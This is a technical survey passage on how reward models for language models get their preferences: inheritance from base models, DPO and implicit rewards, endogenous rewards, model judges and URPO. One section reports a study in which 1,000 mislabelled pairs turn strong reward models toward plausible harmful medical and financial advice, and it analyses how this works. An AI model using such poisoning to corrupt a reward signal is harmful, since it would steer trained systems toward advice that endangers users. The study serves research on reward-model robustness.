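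Both Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with 2,040 words from a dictionary of moral concepts. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on the positive questions also did so on the negative ones. That looks more like a preference for certain vocabulary than a moral outlook, so the results for agency,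 communion and care are the most convincing.

All of these results come from one-word answers. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find high-scoring and low-scoring strings of up to about twenty tokens for one reward model, and the same themes came up. Neither paper tests whether the difference between the families affects the scores of the much longer answers that chatbots usually write.

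### The same split in the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues tested this by calculating the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 questions. They found the same difference as in the reward models, including its reversal on the negative questions.

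The difference appeared both in the chat versions of the two models and in the versions that had only been through pretraining. The second result is more important because the pretrained versions had not been trained on either company's preference data. Meta and Google each train their chat models on their own preference data, so a difference between the chat models could have come from the two companies' labels.

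To find out which words differ most between two language models, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. (Without the first factor this is a form of implicit reward.) The first factor keeps irrelevant tokens from dominating. Suppose that a word has a probability of 3% under Gemma and 30% under Llama. Its score is $0.165 \times 2.3 = 0.38$. A fragment of code that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003, because neither model would ever give it as an answer.

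Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a pair of asterisks that chat models use for bold type. Christian and colleagues then compared every chat version of Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every chat version of Gemma 2 from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. The comparison used only one question, but the split is unlikely to be a quirk of small models.

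### Training on identical labels

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used the same labels and settings for both. They trained with LoRA, which keeps a network's original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them. They trained each reward model on about 77,000 preference pairs, going through the pairs twice, and used it to score its full vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

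The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Each step used 16 pairs, so the narrowing ended after around 50,000 to 65,000 pairs, before either model had finished its first pass through the data.

Training on the labels moved the two models towards each other. In the Gemma-based model, it raised the rank of "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers". In the Llama-based model, it raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision". The same labels therefore increased the reward for agency in one model and decreased it in the other, depending on where each had started.

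Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, and found that about 100,000 were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. This is slightly at odds with the first experiment, in which the gap stopped shrinking well before the data ran out. They report that the source of the data made little difference, but the only run with more than 77,000 comparisons used the second collection, so the greater variety of its examples may also have mattered.

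Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold:

- A reward model that started from Qwen2.5-3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink during training and may have grown, and it was still there after 106,000 comparisons.
- Another research group had trained reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between their Llama-based and Gemma-based versions. That group's method keeps the original unembedding and adds a penalty that preserves the network's ability to write text.

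The second result is especially relevant to whether goals and knowledge are separate, because a penalty designed to preserve the base model's knowledge of language may also have preserved its preferences. Nobody has yet trained the same models with and without the penalty, so the cause could be something else.

The inherited difference probably survives because most preference pairs have nothing to do with it. Someone who picks the better of two explanations of a tax rule doesn't show whether they value freedom more than love. The loss is about the same whichever way the reward model leans, so it keeps its original leaning. If so, a few thousand comparisons directly about agency and communion might close the gap faster than 100,000 general ones, but Christian and colleagues did not try this. Their training curve is also based on a single question, and the models in these runs had only two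 or three billion parameters.

### Inherited skills and family resemblance

Base models pass on abilities as well as leanings. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. A reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also trained 120 reward models, using various base models and data sets.

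In mathematics, the choice of base model mattered more than the labels or the model's size. A reward model that started from the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B picked the correct solution 71.6% of the time. One that started from Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times as large, and trained on the same preference data did so 69.9% of the time. The Qwen chat models are themselves strong at mathematics.

A reward model also inherits the effects of training done between pretraining and reward modelling. With the same preference data, a reward model that started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9 on the benchmark, and one that started from Meta's chat version of that model averaged 72.8. Developers would not object to this kind of inheritance, because a reward model can apply a goal such as "prefer the correct proof" only as well as it can recognise correct proofs.

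A reward model also inherits a slight bias toward text from related language models. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models from the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families rank them. The Allen Institute for AI developed Tulu from Llama. Because some of the eight models may write better than others, the researchers compared how the three families ranked the same responses. Each family ranked responses from related models higher than the other two families did.

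Labels could explain some of this, because one of the two data sets included responses from Tulu models. But the lean remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same data. Their experiment does not identify the cause. A reward model may score text higher when its base model would have assigned that text a high probability, which would also fit the preference for common words.

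The base model also affects how much a policy improves when it trains on the rewards. Malik and colleagues took a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models. Nine reward models that were built from Tulu models and had trained on suitable prompts raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built from Meta's chat model had better benchmark scores than any of those nine but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The Tulu models and Meta's chat model both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the cause of this difference arose after pretraining.

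Malik and colleagues also trained some reward models on data with flipped labels. The worst of these scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below the 25 that guessing would give on most of the benchmark, so it had learned to recognise good responses and give them low rewards. Training with it cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Several of the successful runs used the same base model, but any leanings it contributed did not stop the flipped labels from reversing the reward.

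### Reversing a preference with 1,000 pairs

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) reversed a finished reward model's preferences with a much smaller intervention than flipping a whole data set. They used two strong public models that Skywork had trained on 26 million preference pairs, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. They then trained each model on another 1,000 pairs, all medical or all financial, in which the label favoured the harmful answer.

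The harmful answers sound competent. In one medical example, a parent writes that their two-year-old had a first seizure that morning, with a fever, and now seems fine. Both answers say it was probably a febrile seizure. The good answer advises taking the child to a doctor that day to rule out something like meningitis, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

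The researchers tested the resulting reward models on 799 new pairs in eight areas, including law, careers, home repairs and relationships. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising one writer's style. For comparison, the researchers trained another version of each reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. They also tested the models on pairs built around eight broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The table shows how often each version preferred the harmful answer.

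| Extra training pairs | Advice, Llama-based | Advice, Qwen-based | Broad questions, Llama-based | Broad questions, Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Politer medical answers | 9.5% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Harmful medical answers | 87.6% | 91.5% | 16.9% | 23.7% |
| Harmful financial answers | 97.6% | 95.7% | 36.9% | 51.0% |

The 1,000 labels, which contain at most 125 bytes of information, overturned a preference that 26 million earlier pairs had supported without exception in this test. Inherited leanings can therefore persist in one experiment and be easily reversed in another. The labels in the study of agency and communion were rarely relevant to the question, whereas all 1,000 of these labels pushed in the same direction.

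The reversal also spread well beyond medicine. None of the medical pairs mentioned a lease, a password or a job offer, but the reward model trained on them preferred bad advice on law 97% of the time and on technology 86% of the time. The labels taught it only to prefer harmful medical answers. The spread depended on the network already representing bad advice on different subjects in similar ways, as the equation for unseen responses would predict. Because these networks had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, the experiment can't show how much of that similarity came from pretraining.

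The reward models kept most of their other abilities. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after training on the medical pairs and to 79.0 after training on the financial pairs. Both versions still scored higher than the unaltered Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. Even in the benchmark's safety category, where good responses mostly decline dangerous requests, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, respectively. So the models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice, not harm of every kind. The weaker results on the broad questions also support this conclusion.

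In the politeness comparison, the politer answers were also longer, hedged more, and often left out useful details. The harmful answers in the test tended to hedge too. This may be why the politeness-trained models preferred harm slightly more often than the originals did. The difference from the 88% to 98% in the other versions is still very large.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying chat models on the same pairs and measured how often they assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer. This rose from 24.8% to at most 71.2% for the Llama chat model, and from 22.5% to at most 47.4% for the Qwen one. Reward models appear to be easier to reverse than the language models they are built from, although the comparison is loose because probability and reward are different measures.

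### What changed inside the network

The reward depends on the angle $\alpha$ between the scalar head $w$ and the representation $h$:

$$r = w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

Here $\|w\|$ and $\|h\|$ are the lengths of $w$ and $h$ when drawn as arrows. An angle below 90° gives a positive reward and an angle above 90° a negative one. In the Llama-based model, the lengths stayed at about 0.99 and 145 throughout, so any reward was roughly $144 \cos\alpha$. The angles that Puri and Prakash measured for the average sound and the average harmful answer then give these rewards:

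| Extra training pairs | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Reward, sound answers | Reward, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politer medical answers | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical answers | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial answers | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

In every version, including the polite one, sound and harmful answers moved close together. The angle between the representations of a sound and a harmful answer to the same prompt fell from 27.6° to about 4°, and the gap in reward shrank from 37 points to around 3. Puri and Prakash call this "compression" and attribute it to narrow fine-tuning of any kind.

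The other change happened only with the harmful data. The representations of the two kinds of answer rotated past each other, and the harmful ones ended up 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the head. Near 90°, each degree changes the reward by about 2.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 2.5 points means a 92% chance of being preferred.

The compression happened before the rotation. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the separation between the angles had shrunk by 70%, but the Llama-based models still preferred the sound answer in at least 92% of pairs. Only a few degrees of rotation then remained. It is not yet known whether a reversal needs compression. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this with a penalty that keeps the original gap in reward from shrinking.

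The head hardly changed, although training could have altered every number in it. The cosine between the old and new heads was above 0.9999, and the angle between them was less than half a degree. The preference reversed because the representations changed. Attaching the altered head to the original backbone would give a reward model that still favoured sound advice. Attaching the original head to the altered backbone would leave the preference for harmful advice almost unchanged, so treating the head as a goal slot and restoring its original values would not bring back the original preference.

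Puri and Prakash warn that the head may have barely moved because of their learning rate and because they trained for only one pass. A rough calculation supports this. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate in a typical step. With their settings, changes to the head's 4,096 parameters could have turned it by little more than one degree over the whole run. Reversing the preference without changing the original representations would have required a turn of more than 30 degrees, so the head could not have done it alone. The experiment shows that changing the representations is enough to reverse a goal, but it doesn't show how the change would be divided between head and backbone under other settings.

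Training all the parameters of the Llama-based model on the medical pairs produced a 92.6% preference for harm, so LoRA does not explain the result. But it also raised the figure for the politeness version to 19.4%. Almost every setting had only one run, and both reward models came from the same company.

Puri and Prakash also did not train a policy on any of their altered reward models. Malik and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels shows that a reversed reward can ruin a policy's test scores, but those tests measured ability. A policy trained on the altered models might start giving the same kind of calm, dangerous advice, or it might learn very little because compression leaves only small gaps in reward.

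## Rewards computed from a language model's own predictions

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. Several methods turn these probabilities into rewards without a scalar head, and some of them also need no preference labels. These methods are easiest to follow once you know what a policy becomes when developers train it on a reward.

### The policy that reward training aims for

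Developers rarely train a policy to maximise reward alone. They also penalise it for moving away from the model it started as, which they call the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

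The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the policy still matches the reference model, and it grows as the two differ more.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$, therefore has to be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

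$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own.

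Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of B against A by $e$, about 2.72, whatever they were before.

| Chance of B before training | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 80% | 4 | 10.9 | 92% |

The reward is the same in every row, but one policy usually gives answer A and another almost always gives B. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

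In the formula, the reward and the starting model are separate factors. Developers can change either one alone, but the resulting behaviour depends on both. If developers reverse the reward, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0, a model that began by choosing B 80% of the time will still choose it about 60% of the time, whereas a chess program with its score reversed would play to lose. This happens because the penalty works like a second reward, $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, for answers that were already likely under the starting model, together with a bonus for variety.

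A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and both the 20% model and the 80% model end above 99.9%, but a response that started at one in a billion reaches only about 0.002%. The formula also leaves out a limit of real training, where a policy learns only from responses it writes and may never write the rare ones.

### Direct preference optimization

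Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), used the formula backwards. If every reward leads to a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward, and taking logarithms shows which:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference model does. The second term is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the loss for a preference pair becomes

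$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can train the policy directly on this loss, without training a reward model or using trial and error. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model.

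In the example with A and B, the implicit reward keeps the original reward's gap of 1 but loses its level, which shifts by an amount that depends on the starting model. When training moves B from 20% to 40%, the implicit rewards are $\ln(0.405/0.2) = 0.70$ for B and $\ln(0.595/0.8) = -0.30$ for A. When it moves B from 80% to 92%, they are 0.14 for B and −0.86 for A.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that only this shift is lost. No reward model can recover such a shift from preference labels, and it does not change the best policy. Among all the reward functions that differ only by such a shift, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO can therefore in principle express any goal that a separate reward model could express through preferences.

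DPO leaves no part of the network that holds the goal. The same parameters write the answers and determine the reward, and the reward also depends on a second network, the reference model. The goal is in the difference between the two. Someone who has both can still vary it without new labels, since the best policy for the reversed reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2/\pi$. For the model that went from 20% to 40%, this gives B a probability of about 8%, the same as training on the reversed reward would. (For long texts nobody can compute the sum that makes these probabilities add up to 1, so the method is practical only for choosing among a few candidate answers.)

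### Explicit and implicit rewards from the same labels

Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward and a scalar head often learn different preferences, even when they start from the same language model and learn from the same labels with the same loss.

The researchers' simplest experiment trained reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both kinds of reward model, built on four small language models, learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, reward models with a scalar head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

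One-token answers show part of the reason. The unembedding has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If the rest of the network is frozen, training an implicit reward on a pair changes only the rows for the chosen and rejected tokens. The reward gap between any two other tokens doesn't change, so the model learns nothing about synonyms. Training a scalar head, by contrast, also changes the reward for any answer with a similar representation.

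In longer answers the effect can reverse, because different wordings of the same thought are alternatives for the same places in a sentence. Making one wording more likely can make the others less likely, which lowers their implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds on real preference data, using six chat models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly, averaged over the six models.

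| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
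| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar head did better than the implicit reward when the wording changed. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did ten points better after training on chat, but both performed close to chance after training on mathematics. The researchers do not know why implicit rewards do better on new subjects.

They ruled out a popular explanation that implicit rewards are weak because a model has to learn to produce good answers before its probabilities can rank them. They trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar head, but it could not write a single valid route. A model's probabilities can therefore encode a goal that the model cannot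 achieve.

These experiments show that the learned goal depends on how the reward is computed from the network, as well as on the labels and the base model. The labels and base model were the same in each comparison, and changing how the reward was computed was enough to reverse preferences between paraphrases.

### Rewards without preference labels

DPO still needs preferences from people or an AI. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any model that has learned to predict text already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward.

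Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert. Writing becomes a Markov decision process in which the state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is the text with that token added. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices varied. For such an expert, the probability of each token is

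$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)}$$

where the soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the reward and bonus to expect after choosing $a$. A language model turns its scores for the tokens, called logits, into probabilities with the same formula. Fitting $Q$ to the expert's text is thus the same problem as training a language model on it, and the trained model's logits are a solution.

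The value of a state is $V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracting that value leaves the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Over a whole response, each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first survives:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

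*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) proved that each reward function for text matches exactly one optimal Q-function. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to fine-tuning on example answers.

In the last formula, $V(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks responses by the probability the model assigns them. Unlike the implicit reward in DPO, it does not compare that probability with a reference model's, so it does not cancel out probability that a response has merely because it is common.

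Li and colleagues also bound the error. If the log-probabilities of the expert and the language model differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every token in every context, then for two responses of $H$ tokens, the endogenous reward's predicted probability that one is better differs from the true probability by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. This is because each response's total reward can be off by up to $\alpha H \varepsilon$, so the difference between the two totals can be off by up to $2 \alpha H \varepsilon$, and the sigmoid function changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input.

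For a 500-token answer and $\alpha = 1$, the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. That is a strict limit for a worst case. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts multiplies with every token, so a trained model has to extrapolate to states it has never seen.

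### Common text and good text

The bound is on the distance from the expert, so the argument depends on who the expert is. Li and colleagues assume that the training text comes from an expert who acts near-optimally for the true but unknown reward. This is plausible for carefully chosen example answers, but less plausible for pretraining text, which comes from millions of people who wanted different things and were often wrong.

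Rafailov and colleagues had given a good counterexample two years earlier. If half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time. Under the endogenous reward, the misconception and the truth would score the same. If 90% of writers repeated the misconception, its score would exceed the truth's by $\alpha \ln 9$, or about $2.2\alpha$. They make the same point about code, where the best programming in the training data may be rare.

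The assumption can always hold formally, because any pattern of behaviour is optimal for some reward function. But for ordinary web text, that function rewards resemblance to web text. This is a goal in the mathematical sense, and it comes from the same predictions as the model's knowledge.

The benchmark results are better than this objection suggests. Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and it picked the better response 70.2% of the time on average. Four reward models trained on preference labels averaged between 63.8% and 70.1%. The narrow lead came from the chat category, where the endogenous reward scored 84.7% and the best trained model 71.2%. In mathematics and in code, three of the four trained models did better than the endogenous reward.

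Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a chat model, which Alibaba had already trained after pretraining to give the kind of answer users want. Its probabilities therefore reflect choices about what a good answer is. The result shows that a finished chat model contains a usable reward, but not that predicting web text alone would produce one.

The same study gives some of the clearest evidence that a goal can vary while every parameter stays the same. Li and colleagues instructed the model to answer in the style of one of four fields (academia, business, literature and art, or entertainment) and tested each version on preferences from all four. Each version did best on its own field. With the academic instruction, the endogenous reward matched 76.9% of academic preferences and 52.6% of entertainment preferences. With the entertainment instruction, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%. The researchers supplied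 the instruction, and the model's knowledge determined what counted as a suitable answer in that field.

### The bias towards trivial output

Training a policy on its own endogenous reward raises a puzzle, since the policy already matches the model that supplies the reward. If training kept the same bonus for variety that the theory assumes, the best policy would be the original model and nothing would change. With a KL penalty instead, the formula for the optimum gives

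$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Training therefore exaggerates the preferences the model already had. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 11, so a model that initially gave one of two answers 60% of the time would end up giving it about 99% of the time.

Training a model on a reward computed from its own predictions can help in mathematics if the model's most likely answer tends to be right. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five sets of problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they print, the model before this training drifts into nonsense partway through its solution, so some of the gain may come from suppressing that. They also prove that a second round of this training would add nothing, and they warn that a model could reward its own biases and errors. They suggest correcting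 for this with occasional human feedback.

In open-ended writing, the most likely sentence is often a cliché. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that policies trained on rewards computed from a language model's own predictions became repetitive and lost content, a problem they call triviality bias. For a single token, always choosing the most probable one gives the highest expected reward.

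Their correction uses two models, a general one, $\pi_b$, and a specialist, $\pi_s$, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. The reward for a token is

$$\ln \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

The last factor has the same form as DPO's implicit reward and is higher for tokens that are more typical of good writing than of text in general. The factor in front of it shrinks the correction for tokens that are already almost certain. With $k = \lambda = 1$, a safe token with a probability of 90% under the specialist and 85% under the general model scores about −0.10, while a distinctive token that rises from 3% under the general model to 30% under the specialist scores +0.41. Without the correction, the safe token would score higher, at −0.11 compared with −1.20.

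Despite the bias, training with the uncorrected reward improved a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model on eight of nine writing scores. Training with the corrected reward produced higher scores on all nine. On WritingBench, one of the three writing tests, the gap between the two rewards was largest in literature and arts, where the fine-tuned model scored 63.1 before this training, 64.6 after training with the uncorrected reward and 67.8 after training with the corrected one. Two other language models scored the writing, so the results partly reflect what those models rate highly.

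The specialist learned from thousands of writing samples that somebody had selected for quality, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as free of external supervision. In later training, they also included a reference text from the data set in each group of outputs that the policy learned from. The selected texts replace the preference labels as the outside source of the goal.

### Judges that answer in words

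Developers can ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the reward, instead of the probability of the response itself. This can separate what is true from what people often say, as far as the model has learned the difference. A common misconception is probable as text, for example, but the model can still assign a low probability to "yes" when asked whether it is correct.

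*TOPReward* (2026) rewards a robot by showing a model a video of the robot's movements, along with a statement that the robot is completing a named task. The reward is the probability that the model continues with "True". Developers set a new goal by typing in a different task.

GRAM, a reward model by Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), instead compares two responses. It is prompted to choose the better one based on quality, relevance and clarity, and the reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to the labels "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the responses. GRAM first learns to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then learns from human preferences. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model with a scalar head.

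Other judges write out their reasons. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt and its responses and writes principles for judging that case. It then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. Because the text varies between runs, developers can run the model many times and add up the scores, using a small reward model with a scalar head to filter out poor critiques.

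An early experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that such a judge doesn't supply its own goal, even though nobody gives it the principles. They had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that led it to the same verdict as the preference labels. The table shows accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench.

| Judge | No principles | Judge's own principles | Principles filtered by labels |
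|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o did no better with its own principles, and both judges did best with the filtered ones. A language model can produce many reasonable principles, and the labels show which ones matter to people.

DeepSeek-GRM's training uses labels in the same way. Developers first fine-tune it on critiques whose scores agree with the labels. During reinforcement learning, it then receives a reward of +1 if it gives the labelled best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. The model draws on its own knowledge to write principles, but the labels determine which principles it learns to write.

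### AI feedback from written principles

People can also write the principles themselves, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model criticises responses according to these principles, replacing human labels about harmlessness. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional AI together with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a second language model supplies the preferences. In one variant of RLAIF, developers skip the reward model and ask the second model for a score during training.

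The principles come from outside the judge, and people can edit them without changing its parameters. In this respect they are closer to the reward function in the robot example than a trained scalar head is. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" produces no reward until a model decides which response is less harmful. As in Hibbard's proposal, the effect of a fixed written specification depends on what the model has learned. Two judges with the same principles can give different rewards if they differ in knowledge or in what they inherited from pretraining.

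Once a policy has been trained on the judge's verdicts, editing the principles does not change the policy's behaviour. The developers would have to collect new verdicts and retrain the policy.

### One network that answers and grades

In most of these methods, the judge stays frozen while the policy learns. In URPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, a single network writes the answers and grades them, and training changes both abilities at once.

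Each batch of training data mixes three kinds of task:

- For mathematics and coding problems with known solutions, an automatic check supplies the reward.
- For sets of responses that people or an AI have already ranked, the network scores the responses and earns a reward for matching the ranking. The measure is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the network swaps two neighbours among three responses, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, and earns $1/3$.
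- For open-ended requests, the network writes eight responses, reads them all in one prompt and scores them. Those scores are the rewards for writing them.

Ziegler and colleagues had earlier tried to make one model both write and grade responses, but they had too few labels for it to work. URPO treats grading as another writing task, so the same training procedure covers both.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for a separate reward model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 16.46, compared with 12.08 for a policy trained with the separate reward model. Learning to answer and learning to grade therefore seem to help each other, at least in a model of this size.

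URPO stores the goal in the same parameters as the network's knowledge, so any training step that improves the network's mathematics can also change how it grades an essay. The goal still has outside sources, namely the ranked responses, the known solutions and the wording of the grading prompt. Lu and colleagues included the ranked responses to stop the network from learning to give itself high scores for poor work. Developers can still change the goal by changing the rankings, but doing so also trains the parameters that hold the network's knowledge.

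## How MuZero learns to predict reward

URPO and the other methods in the last section start from a language model that had already learned a great deal before anyone gave it a goal. MuZero starts from random parameters and learns how a game works and what the game rewards at the same time. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* as a successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero planned by trying out moves in a simulator that contained the game's rules, while MuZero plans with a model that it learns from playing. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

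### Three functions

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent screens of a video game, into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy $p$ and a value $v$:

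$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscripts count imagined steps into the future. The value is a prediction of the discounted sum of all later rewards. The policy gives each action a probability, which the planner uses to help decide which actions to try.

Only $h$ receives real observations. After the first latent state, MuZero predicts future latent states without generating the observations that would go with them. The function $g$ predicts both the next latent state and the reward, so it fills the roles of both $P$ and $R$ in a Markov decision process, much like the single function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that Sutton and Barto use.

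### Adding up predicted rewards

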